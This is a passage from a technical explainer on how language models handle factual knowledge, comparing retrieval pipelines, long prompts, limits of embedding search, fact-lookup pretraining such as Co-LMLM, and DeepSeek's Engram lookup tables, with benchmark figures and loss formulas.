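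The next step was to make search a tool that the model can use repeatedly. The model writes a query, reads the results and either answers or writes a better query. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jetriever*, cite a comparison on questions about long chat histories, in which the average score was 48.8 percent with one BM25 search and 58.2 percent when a model searched repeatedly with BM25. As of 2026, the leading chatbots search the web this way and open pages before they answer. Systems for company documents often still use a fixed pipeline. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, describe fetching more documents than needed and then reranking them as common practice.

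Repeated search helps only if the model produces the right query. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user tells an assistant about a nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the request doesn't mention nuts, so a search for macarons won't find the allergy. The model would have to include allergies in its searches, along with anything else that might matter. On 125 requests of this kind, BM25 ranked the relevant earlier exchange first in 1.6 percent of cases, and a small embedding model never did. A-RAG, a system that searches repeatedly, led to a suitable answer in only 7.2 percent.

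Li and colleagues had a language model score every stored exchange for usefulness instead. It ranked the crucial exchange first in 84.8 percent of cases, and the final answers were suitable in 76 percent, close to the 84 percent the answering model achieved when given the fact directly. In a smaller comparison on 20 requests, two scorers built on large language models placed the crucial exchange in their top 50 in 90 percent of cases, while a scorer built on a much smaller language model did so in 30 percent. The larger models seem to contain more world knowledge. If so, good retrieval itself depends on knowledge in the weights. The group designed this test to expose the weakness, so it doesn't show how often the problem comes up in ordinary use. The method is also hard to scale. Scoring 241 exchanges cost less than a cent per request, but at the same price per item, scoring the 21 million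 Wikipedia chunks would cost about $700 per question.

### Putting everything in the prompt

If all the documents fit in the prompt, a system doesn't need to search. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a single prompt containing 46 short documents and 1,000 questions, and it picked the right two documents for every question. The best embedding model put only 54 percent of the right documents in its top two. With everything in the prompt, nobody has to choose chunk boundaries or guess the right query, and the model can connect any document with any other.

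A long prompt can replace retrieval for a contract or a staff handbook, but the web is too large to fit in one. The 46 documents come to about 4,600 tokens, while the chunks that Lewis and colleagues made from Wikipedia contain about 2.1 billion words. The model also has to process the whole prompt to answer even a small question, and the developer still has to decide which documents each user may see.

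Even when the whole text fits in the prompt, reading all of it isn't always best. On MemoryAgentBench, a test of memory over long histories, GPT-4o-mini without a retriever scored 49.2 percent on finding specific facts and 46.2 percent on questions about the history as a whole. With BM25 choosing the passages, it scored 60.5 percent on the specific facts but only 35.6 percent on the broader questions. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may handle long prompts better, but the drop on broader questions makes sense because no single passage can answer a question about a whole novel. Longer prompts also make retrieval easier, because a system with room for 100 passages can use a less precise search than one with room for five.

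### Passages that search misses

Splitting documents into chunks can separate a fact from the words that identify it. An article might begin with "Marta Dunn won Kelby's election on Thursday" and continue, 100 words later, "She will take office in January." If the cut falls between the two sentences, the second chunk contains neither her name nor the town's, and a search for the date she takes office will probably miss it. Overlapping the chunks helps near the boundaries but makes the index larger.

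In a large chunk, one relevant sentence can get lost among unrelated ones. When Li and colleagues scored whole conversations instead of single exchanges, the right item came first in 49.6 percent of cases, down from 84.8 percent. It reached the top ten slightly more often, but that was easier with only 47 conversations to rank, compared with 241 exchanges.

Some questions need many documents. Weller and colleagues give the example "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", from a collection whose questions have 20 relevant documents each. A system that passes five chunks to the model can't produce the full list, however well it ranks them. Reranking also can't recover documents that the first search missed. Li and colleagues dropped the shortlist because a similarity search discards the nut allergy before reranking.

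### What a single embedding can't do

Weller and colleagues argue that embedding search also has a mathematical limit. Suppose a datastore holds n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there is a question that should return exactly that set. Suppose too that each relevant document must outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ, so that small errors don't change the result. If all embeddings have length 1 in the geometric sense, the number d of entries in each must satisfy

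d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

To see why, take two questions that should return different sets of documents. Some document A belongs only to the first set, and some document B only to the second. A must score at least 2γ higher than B for the first question, and at least 2γ lower for the second. This is possible only if the two question embeddings are at least 2γ apart. Each set needs its own question embedding, and all of these embeddings lie on a sphere. A sphere in d dimensions can hold only a limited number of points that are at least 2γ apart.

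With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to be able to return every possible pair from a million documents, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. For sets of 1,000 from a billion documents, they need at least 6,177, while the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. No search engine has to return every possible set of 1,000 documents, but users can join unrelated topics with "and" or "or", and Weller and colleagues expect such searches to become more common.

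They also built a test called LIMIT, in which each document lists things that an invented person likes and each question asks who likes one of them. Every question has two correct documents, and together the questions cover almost every pair among 46 documents. In the full version, which adds 49,954 irrelevant documents, the best embedding model found 18.9 percent of the correct documents in its top 100, compared with 93.6 percent for BM25.

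The theorem probably does not explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the answers, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, whereas real models failed with thousands of dimensions. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to return every set of k documents, so five are enough for LIMIT's pairs. *R<sup>2k</sup> is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also proves that the required number depends on k and not on the size of the datastore. Both results allow the gap between right and wrong documents to be arbitrarily small. In the revised version of their paper, Weller and colleagues accept this but object that the construction needs unlimited numerical precision.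 The objection is fair, because for pairs from 50,000 documents, a formula in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) guarantees only a margin smaller than 10<sup>−20</sup>, which is too fine for ordinary computer arithmetic.

Bangachev and colleagues also prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough for a usable gap, one close to the largest possible in any number of dimensions. Going from a million documents to a billion raises log n by only 50%, so a growing datastore is not much of a problem. Questions with hundreds of relevant documents remain a problem, since the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k.

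Wikum and colleagues measured how much the geometry of embeddings limits retrieval in practice. For each question with a known answer in 20 datasets, they calculated a question embedding that would retrieve the right documents from a fixed index. On nearly all the datasets, these embeddings could find at least 95 percent of the right documents, whereas trained encoders rarely found more than half. Because the embeddings were calculated using the known answers, no encoder may be able to match them from the question alone. Still, the results show that a correct search is usually possible with the existing document embeddings, and that the encoder fails to turn new questions into the right embeddings. After fine-tuning on a set of questions that require reasoning, one large encoder found 98 percent of the right documents for its training questions but 25 percent for new ones.

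More training may not always fix this. Wikum and colleagues constructed a task that a small network could do perfectly, but that any method relying only on averages over the training data would need an exponential number of steps to learn. They admit that the task is contrived, and a method that looks at individual examples can solve it quickly.

Developers can also get around the limit with multi-vector systems, which store an embedding for each token of a document and compare each token of the question with its closest match. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, give a family of search tasks for which single embeddings would have to be exponentially large and multi-vector ones would not. After Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned a multi-vector model, it found 99.8 percent of the right documents for new LIMIT questions, against 6.8 percent for a large single-embedding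 model. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that such results don't prove an advantage on every task, and that storage grows with the number of tokens. Keyword search needs fewer resources but is sensitive to wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent and one embedding model's fell by 39 percent.

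According to VentureBeat, Weller's team recommends hybrid search, and takes it as evidence of the geometric limit when a system keeps finding only one of several relevant documents. Given what Wikum and colleagues found, a poor question encoder is at least as likely to be the cause. Either way, a developer may be able to tell in advance which facts a retriever will miss. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that simple classifiers can predict these blind spots.

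## The case for training models not to memorise facts

When a retriever misses the report on Kelby's election, the model answers from its weights and names Hollis. Some researchers would prefer a model that had never memorised Hollis's name. Its weights would hold skill in language and reasoning, and the facts would be kept in an outside store.

### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for training models not to memorise facts in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He said that pretraining does two unrelated things. It gives the model knowledge, and it makes the model intelligent by building up internal algorithms for solving problems and learning from the prompt. Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, which he calls the "cognitive core".

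A smaller model would be cheaper to run, but Karpathy also thinks that the knowledge itself holds models back, because they rely on it too much. He finds AI agents weak at tasks unlike anything on the internet and suspects that they would do better if they had memorised less. A language model can sometimes recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do after one reading. Karpathy considers people's poorer memory an advantage, because it forces them to look for general patterns.

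Karpathy also gave an example from his own programming, which Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy had written his own version of a standard piece of code, and the models helping him kept trying to put the standard one back. Mowshowitz has noticed the same habit but explains it differently. He thinks it is reasonable for a model to default to the standard code, and the fault is that it keeps doing so after being told otherwise. If he is right, models may need to make better use of the prompt, and no knowledge would have to be removed.

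Karpathy guessed that a billion parameters might be enough for a good core, when he put the leading models at around a trillion. Given a factual question, such a model would recognise that it didn't know the answer and look it up. He blames the size of current models on their training text, which is mostly junk that takes many parameters to compress. In a 2024 post that Willison (2024) quoted, he had already argued that models must grow before they can shrink, because training text mixes demonstrations of thinking with knowledge and it takes a strong model to rewrite that text into something a small one can learn from. He would still keep a basic curriculum and drop the esoteric facts, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't think in its head.

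Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar ideal at a conference in June 2025: "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with every possible tool and room for a trillion tokens of context (Constellation Research, *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman*, 2025). He called using a model as a database "sort of ridiculous" and expensive. He also said OpenAI wasn't about to release the tiny model he described. GPT-5, which came out two months later, had nearly all of Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts in its weights.

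In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke notes that finding the most important email in an inbox doesn't require knowing the order of the kings of England, yet an ordinary model computes with the weights that store it. A cognitive core, trained to reason without memorising such facts, could run all day at almost no cost if it were small enough for a phone. But Goedecke doubts that this will work, because people learn to reason from concrete examples, and a model that lost the examples might also lose the ability to reason. Mowshowitz predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong, arguing that knowledge is integral to thinking. A compact model in *HRM-Text* (2026) does well on mathematics problems after training on only 40 billion different tokens, but its developers haven't yet connected it to a store of facts.

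### Earlier models with a store attached

Researchers had attached stores to language models well before this debate. kNN-LM, from 2020, keeps a datastore of contexts from earlier text, each with the token that came next. To predict a token, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and mixes their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

p(token) = λ × p<sub>neighbours</sub>(token) + (1 − λ) × p<sub>model</sub>(token)

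Suppose λ is 0.25, the neighbours give "Dunn" a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.1. The mixture gives "Dunn" a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so if the model is confident about "Hollis", the mixture can still favour "Hollis" despite the neighbours.

RETRO, from 2022, uses retrieval during pretraining. It searches an external store for chunks of text similar to its input, and additional attention layers bring information from those chunks into the hidden states. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, credit this kind of training with reducing memorisation. But it doesn't prevent memorisation, because the model is still trained to predict every fact in its training text, including facts that the store already holds.

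### Replacing memorised facts with lookups

Zhao and colleagues changed what the model practises. They call the result a limited memory language model, and they build it in four steps.

1. A language model marks the facts in the training text. GPT-4o did this for 1,000 documents. Zhao and colleagues used a smaller model to discard the most doubtful tenth of its work, then trained another small model on the rest to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
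2. Each fact goes into a database as an entity, a relation and a value. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. The whole corpus produced 54.6 million such entries.
3. The annotating model writes a lookup into the text in front of each fact. The example now runs "Napoleon was born on", then the query (Napoleon, birth date), then the returned value, and then the date again as it stood in the original sentence.
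4. The new model pretrains on this text in the usual way, except that the loss leaves out the returned values.

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Here it is

L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> m<sub>t</sub> log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>)

where x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t and x<sub>&lt;t</sub> is everything before it. The factor m<sub>t</sub> is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 everywhere else. A badly written query therefore raises the loss, and so does failing to state the date afterwards. Failing to guess the returned value costs nothing. By the time the model has to state the date, the same date is a few tokens back in the text, so the model can copy it and gains little by memorising it.

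After training, the model writes a query whenever it reaches a fact. A program finds the closest entity and relation in the database, inserts the value and lets the model continue. If nothing is similar enough, the lookup fails and the developer can detect the failure. Zhao and colleagues want a restaurant chain's assistant to be unable to answer questions about prescription medicine, and leaving medicine out of its database is a simple way to attempt that.

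Zhao and colleagues tested models with between 124 and 382 million parameters on FactScore, in which a model writes short biographies and is scored on the share of its statements that a trusted source supports. Their largest model scored 31.9 percent, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is about 18 times the size. Factual precision kept rising as they increased the share of facts that went into the database, up to 100 percent of the facts. This result is compatible with Karpathy's wish to keep a basic curriculum, because the facts were all details about named entities.

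Much of what people know about a place doesn't fit the format of entity, relation and value. For example, "Hollis lost support after he sold the town hall" has no obvious way to be split into those three parts. A written query also has to come close to the database's wording, and it adds tokens to every answer. *KARLA* (2026) takes a related approach for people who already have a knowledge base, and generates the training data from it.

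### Querying with a hidden state

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) replaced the written query with a hidden state. To look up a fact, the model, Co-LMLM, produces a single token, and the final layer's hidden state at that token is the query. A program compares the query with the keys in the store, which are also embeddings, and inserts the text that belongs to the closest key. The model then continues, usually by restating the fact in its own sentence.

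Co-LMLM can store any short piece of text as a value, so facts no longer have to fit into an entity, a relation and a value. Its queries also draw on all the preceding text. To measure how much this helps, Feldman and colleagues trained a version that writes out a question in plain English before each lookup. That version answered 7.5 percent of a set of hard factual questions correctly, compared with 21.7 percent for Co-LMLM, and took 28.6 milliseconds to form each query instead of 2.2.

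A person checking the work of Zhao and colleagues' model can read both the question and the answer, but with Co-LMLM they can read only the answer, because the query is a list of numbers. Co-LMLM's stored facts are still readable, unlike the entries in an embedding table such as Engram's, and each one is linked to its source document.

Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents, which were used to train two small models to prepare the training text. One marks the facts, and the other writes a question and a reworded answer for each, so that the model being trained gets used to retrieved text that differs from the sentence around it. Feldman and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to check 790 of the resulting annotations and reviewed several documents themselves. The small models had missed only 19 of 723 facts, but just 76 percent of the annotations were correct in every part. Some questions gave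 away information from later in the document, which could put facts back into the weights.

### The two parts of Co-LMLM's loss

Co-LMLM has to learn to write text and to search, and the same network does both. Its loss adds the two together:

L = L<sub>NTP</sub> + λ L<sub>CL</sub>

Feldman and colleagues set λ to 0.25. The first term is the next-token loss, restricted to positions outside the facts:

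L<sub>NTP</sub> = −Σ<sub>t∉M</sub> log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>)

M is the set of positions after an opening marker, up to and including the closing one. The opening marker stays in the loss because the model has to learn when to look something up. The program adds the closing marker.

The second term is a contrastive loss, which trains the hidden states to work as search queries. For the i-th fact in a batch of training text, let f<sub>i</sub> be the hidden state at the opening marker in the document and q<sub>i</sub> the hidden state at the end of the matching question. Feldman and colleagues scale both to length 1. The model should be able to pick the right question out of all those in the batch, and the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right one is

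ℓ<sub>i</sub>(f→q) = log [ exp(f<sub>i</sub>·q<sub>i</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(f<sub>i</sub>·q<sub>k</sub>/τ) ]

where the dot is the inner product and τ is a constant, 0.07, that magnifies small differences. A matching formula, ℓ<sub>i</sub>(q→f), starts from the question and picks out the right place in a document. For a batch of B facts,

L<sub>CL</sub> = −(1/2B) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ ℓ<sub>i</sub>(f→q) + ℓ<sub>i</sub>(q→f) ]

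Suppose an article contains the words "Kelby's mayor, Marta Dunn", and the annotators have paired her name with "Who is the mayor of Kelby?" The batch also has a question about the mayor of the next town and one about Kelby's market. If the inner products of the hidden state at Dunn's name with the three questions are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the right question gets a probability of 94 percent and adds 0.06 to the loss for matching names to questions. If the question about the next town's mayor scored 0.75 instead, the probability would drop to 67 percent and the loss would rise to 0.40. Training would then push the hidden state at Dunn's name away from that question.

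After training, Feldman and colleagues run the model over the whole corpus and save the hidden state at every opening marker as a key, with the fact's text as its value. The contrastive loss never compares two documents directly. But if two articles both name Kelby's mayor, the loss trains their hidden states to match much the same question, so the states should end up close together. The model can therefore use a half-finished sentence about Kelby to retrieve a fact from an article worded quite differently.

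### Results at 135 and 360 million parameters

Feldman and colleagues trained Co-LMLM at two sizes on Wikipedia, with a store of about 240 million items from the same text. For comparison, they trained ordinary models and models with written relational queries. At the larger size, they also trained an ordinary model and a Co-LMLM on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. On 1,000 Simple English Wikipedia articles that none of the models had trained on, Co-LMLM reduced perplexity from 14.4 to 11.8 at 135 million parameters and from 14.0 to 10.5 at 360 million. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because the test inserts a lookup wherever the annotators marked a fact, even where the model might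 not have made one. When Feldman and colleagues added a penalty for this, Co-LMLM still had lower perplexity.

The store has to cover the subject, and the Wikipedia store did poorly on 895 ordinary web documents. A store of 2.2 billion items, drawn from both Wikipedia and the web pages, brought perplexity well below that of SmolLM2-360M, a model of the same design that had trained on 40 times as much text, including the test documents. Making the store nine times as large hardly affected results on Simple English Wikipedia, so the extra items didn't prevent the retrieval of the right ones.

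The table gives factual precision in percent. PopQA contains questions about obscure entities, SimpleQA Verified contains 1,000 hard questions with short answers, and T-REx contains factual statements to complete. All Co-LMLM rows use the smaller, Wikipedia-only store.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135M, ordinary | 6.4 | 15.2 | 0.1 | 38.2 | 10.4 |
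| 135M, written queries | 13.4 | 27.2 | 6.2 | 42.9 | 23.1 |
| 135M, Co-LMLM | 28.4 | 47.3 | 18.2 | 40.5 | 35.0 |
| 360M, ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| 360M, written queries | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| 360M, Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| 360M, ordinary, web text | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| 360M, Co-LMLM, web text | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

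The gains are large on every benchmark except T-REx. Making Co-LMLM bigger helped much less than giving it an external store of facts. On PopQA and FactScore, the 135-million-parameter version did as well as the 360-million-parameter version, as one would expect if the facts come from outside the weights.

To test how much factual knowledge remained in the weights, Feldman and colleagues prevented the web-trained Co-LMLM from opening lookups. Its score on SimpleQA Verified fell from 21.7 to 0.5 percent, but the ordinary model also answered almost none of those questions correctly. On T-REx, which is more informative, Co-LMLM fell to 33.3 percent, while the ordinary model scored 50.5 percent from memory. Co-LMLM therefore seems to have memorised fewer facts, though it must still have memorised many to complete a third of the statements. Part of the drop may also come from blocking lookups,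 which the model had used throughout pretraining.

Most of the model's remaining mistakes are search mistakes. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, it got 45 wrong. It retrieved the wrong text in 32 of these, never looked up the right thing in 12, and had the answer but failed to state it in only one. When asked for the director of a film called *The Photo*, it retrieved text about a cinematographer and then wrote about a photographic magazine. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised the SimpleQA Verified score to 27.6 percent, but on the full PopQA set it made 63 correct answers wrong while fixing 101 wrong ones.

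### A small model with a store against large models without one

Feldman and colleagues note that Co-LMLM's score of 21.7 percent on SimpleQA Verified is about level with GPT-4o-mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. That is remarkable for a model with 360 million parameters, but the comparison is uneven. The benchmark measures parametric knowledge, so the large models answered from memory, while Co-LMLM could search a store made from Wikipedia. The large models can also search in everyday use. They are also old by now, since GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

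The parameter count also leaves out most of the system. The model's 360 million weights take up 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. The compression settings that Feldman and colleagues report imply 240 bytes per key for the smaller store, or 58 gigabytes in total. They compressed the larger store's keys to 96 bytes each, but these still take up about 211 gigabytes. Neither figure includes the text of the facts. The model needs little compute to run because it reads only one item per lookup, but it depends on a large database.

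An ordinary model of the same size with plain retrieval is a fairer comparison. Feldman and colleagues gave the web-trained model the top four Wikipedia passages from a keyword search. It then scored 42.5 percent on TriviaQA and 86.4 percent on T-REx, well ahead of Co-LMLM's 36.9 and 54.5. Co-LMLM did better on PopQA, with 50.6 percent against 33.9, and on SimpleQA Verified, with 21.7 against 15.3. The test itself may explain much of the T-REx result. Zhao and colleagues point out that its statements come word for word from Wikipedia, which makes the right passage very easy to find. The two systems also searched different copies of Wikipedia. When Co-LMLM received the retrieved passages as well, it reached 27.8 percent on SimpleQA Verified and 48.8 percent on TriviaQA, so a developer can use both methods together.

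### What nobody has tested at scale

These experiments stop at 382 million parameters. Karpathy's imagined core is nearly three times as large, and a trillion-parameter model is more than 2,600 times as large. The advantage is likely to change with size. At Allen-Zhu and Li's best rate of 2 bits per parameter, 360 million parameters have room for about 90 million short biographical facts, fewer than the number of items in Co-LMLM's smaller store. *KARLA* cites theoretical work that favours lookup over memorising when capacity is limited, as it is in a model this small. At the same rate, a trillion parameters could hold about 250 billion such facts. For a model that size, the case for an outside store would depend less on saving space and more on being able to inspect and change what the model relies on.

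It is also unclear how this training would affect the skills that Karpathy wants to keep. Co-LMLM matched the ordinary web-trained model on five tests of common sense and simple science, with averages of 55.1 and 55.0 percent, but these multiple-choice tests require little of the long reasoning that people use large models for. The factual tests were also narrow, mostly covering the kind of fact found in Wikipedia, and Feldman and colleagues leave other fields for later work.

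Fine-tuning is another unsolved problem, because it changes the hidden states that Co-LMLM uses as queries, and they may no longer match keys that an earlier version of the model produced. A developer could produce new keys by running the new model over the whole corpus, but might have to do that after every round of training. Zhao and colleagues' written queries avoid this problem because a separate embedding model does the matching and its weights don't change.

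## The case for storing facts in embedding tables inside the model

A model like Co-LMLM has to pause generation to search an outside database. Other researchers propose keeping the facts inside the model, in a large table of trained embeddings built for lookup. The model reads a few rows of the table at each token, so it needs no search queries, and its layers have less to memorise.

### Early attempts with knowledge graphs

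The first designs took their facts from knowledge graphs. In 2019, researchers at Tsinghua University and Huawei built ERNIE on top of BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words. A separate algorithm first gave each entity in Wikidata a vector, chosen so that the vector for "Kelby" plus the vector for "has mayor" would come out close to the vector for "Marta Dunn". A program then matched names in the text to entities, and additional layers merged each name's hidden state w with its entity vector e:

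h = f(W<sub>t</sub>w + W<sub>e</sub>e + b)

Training determines the values of W<sub>t</sub>, W<sub>e</sub> and b, and f is a simple non-linear function. To make the model use the vectors, the researchers hid some of them and trained it to predict which entity each name referred to. ERNIE did better than BERT at tasks such as identifying the relation between two names in a sentence.

K-BERT, from Peking University and Tencent, appeared in the same year and added facts as words instead of vectors. "Marta Dunn is visiting Paris" might become "Marta Dunn mayor Kelby is visiting Paris capital France". Adding too many facts, even true ones, could distort the meaning of a sentence, a problem K-BERT's developers called knowledge noise. They reduced it by restricting attention, so that "capital France" could exchange information with "Paris" but not with "Marta Dunn". They also numbered the tokens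 so that "is" still counted as coming straight after "Dunn".

Both systems need a knowledge graph and a program that identifies which entity a name refers to. Engram works without them because it learns the contents of its table during pretraining.

### How Engram reads its table

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Engram in January 2026. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that much of a text consists of names and stock phrases whose meaning hardly varies. An ordinary model has to work out that meaning in its layers every time such a phrase occurs.

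Suppose the model splits "Kelby" into the tokens "Kel" and "by", and is processing "by" in "the mayor of Kelby". Engram uses the last two tokens, "Kel by", and the last three, "of Kel by". It treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent. A table with a row for every possible pair would still need billions of rows, so Engram uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any phrase into a row number in a table of manageable size. Different phrases can get the same row number, so Engram keeps eight tables for each phrase length, each with its own hash function. Two phrases that share a row in one table will probably have separate rows in the other seven.

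For the last n tokens, g<sub>n</sub>, the k-th table E<sub>n,k</sub> with hash function φ<sub>n,k</sub> supplies the row

e<sub>n,k</sub> = E<sub>n,k</sub>[φ<sub>n,k</sub>(g<sub>n</sub>)]

Engram joins the sixteen rows end to end into one long vector, e. This vector depends only on the last three tokens, so it is the same whether "the bank" means a lender or the side of a river. To take account of the rest of the text, Engram computes a gate from the hidden state h, which already contains information from earlier tokens:

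k = W<sub>K</sub>e, v = W<sub>V</sub>e

α = σ( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d )

W<sub>K</sub> and W<sub>V</sub> are trained weights, RMSNorm scales a vector to a standard length, d is the number of entries in the hidden state, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate α controls how much of v passes through, and it is very sensitive to the angle between h and k. With 2,560 entries, as in DeepSeek's test models, the number inside σ is about 50.6 times the cosine of that angle, ignoring some trained scaling factors. Raising the cosine from −0.05 to 0.05 therefore raises the gate from 0.07 to 0.93. Engram then mixes in the gated values from a few earlier positions and adds the result to the hidden state.

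Training adjusts the rows together with all the other weights, so the rows for "Kel by" come to hold whatever helped predict the text around the town's name. Nobody writes "Marta Dunn" into a row by hand. Engram can take over much of the first step that Geva and colleagues traced, in which the early layers gather information about a name. The layers still have to detect that the question is about the mayor and extract Dunn's name.

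The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows before the model needs them and keep the table in ordinary memory instead of the scarce memory on the graphics chip. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8 percent.

### The comparison at 27 billion parameters

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a table is a good use of parameters by training two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 72 selectable experts. The other had 55 experts and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for Engram tables at layers 2 and 15. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token. A third model was larger overall because its table had 18.5 billion parameters. The scores are in percent.

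| Benchmark | Subject | No table | 5.7B table | 18.5B table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | obscure entities | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
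| HumanEval | programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The table improved results on every benchmark, but it helped reasoning more than factual recall. Scores on PopQA, the purest test of rare facts here, hardly changed until the table had more than tripled in size. A lookup table seems to store obscure facts only about as well as experts with the same number of parameters.

The table also can't replace the experts. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues varied how they divided the parameters not used for each token between the table and the experts. Giving the table 20 to 25 percent worked best. When its share was too large, the model lost capacity it needed for computation that depends on context.

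### Why reasoning improved

Cheng and colleagues think the table frees the early layers for other work. They reproduce an example from earlier research, in which a model processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". The hidden state at "Wales" represents a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the next two, and Diana only in the sixth. A table can supply this information almost at once, which effectively makes the network deeper.

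The evidence is a comparison of hidden states across the two models. Hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without a table. But the comparison was made at the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should help most. It shows that the Engram model recognises names sooner, but is only indirect evidence that the spare layers go to reasoning.

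The phrase memory in *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contains no new knowledge. It averages the model's existing embeddings for the last few tokens and adds the average to the hidden state when the two point in a similar direction, without any training. Average scores on ten benchmarks still rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in six small models, while PopQA rose by at most 0.3. Giving a model a summary of the current phrase may therefore help even if it adds no facts, and some of Engram's benefit could come from the same effect.

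Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in a trained model. The model kept only 29 percent of its TriviaQA score, but 81 to 93 percent of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge, but this may overstate its role. The layers had trained with the table from the start, so without it they may fail to recognise a name and therefore fail to retrieve facts they do store. The model trained without a table did almost as well on TriviaQA as the model with one, which shows that layers can store most of this knowledge.

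### Released models and successors

Engram went from an experiment to a released model within the year. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in two Engram modules. Each module has 24 tables, eight each for phrases of two, three and four tokens. Each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. For each token, the model reads 48 rows, or 12,288 of the 196 billion numbers. The model differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so we can't tell from its overall performance how much the tables contribute. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also uses hashed phrase embeddings with a gate, according to Qu and colleagues.

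Training such a large table from scratch takes a lot of compute, and a bigger model may already represent the same phrases well. For *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a trained 35-billion-parameter model over the million most frequent phrases of each length from two to four tokens. They saved its hidden state at the end of each phrase and used the saved states as fixed table rows in a new, smaller model. The new model uses the row for the longest phrase that exactly matches the text, or ordinary Engram tables if no phrase matches.

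Models with 2.8 billion trainable parameters averaged 51.95 percent on nine benchmarks without a table, 52.43 with plain Engram and 53.86 with the borrowed rows. That size excludes the borrowed rows, which add about 6 billion fixed numbers for each layer that uses them. In a smaller test at 0.92 billion parameters, plain Engram averaged 45.03 percent, against 45.62 without a table. The whole deficit comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which Engram scored 46.97 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. On the other eight benchmarks, Engram averaged 44.8 percent and the model without a table 44.3.

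### Changing a fact in the table

The rows of an Engram table aren't readable text. A developer who wants to replace Hollis with Dunn can calculate which rows belong to "Kel by", but can't tell which numbers in them to change. The same rows are also used for the town's market, its history and everything else about Kelby. Borrowed rows are a little more transparent, because each belongs to a single known phrase and a developer could delete it, but their contents are just as hard to read.

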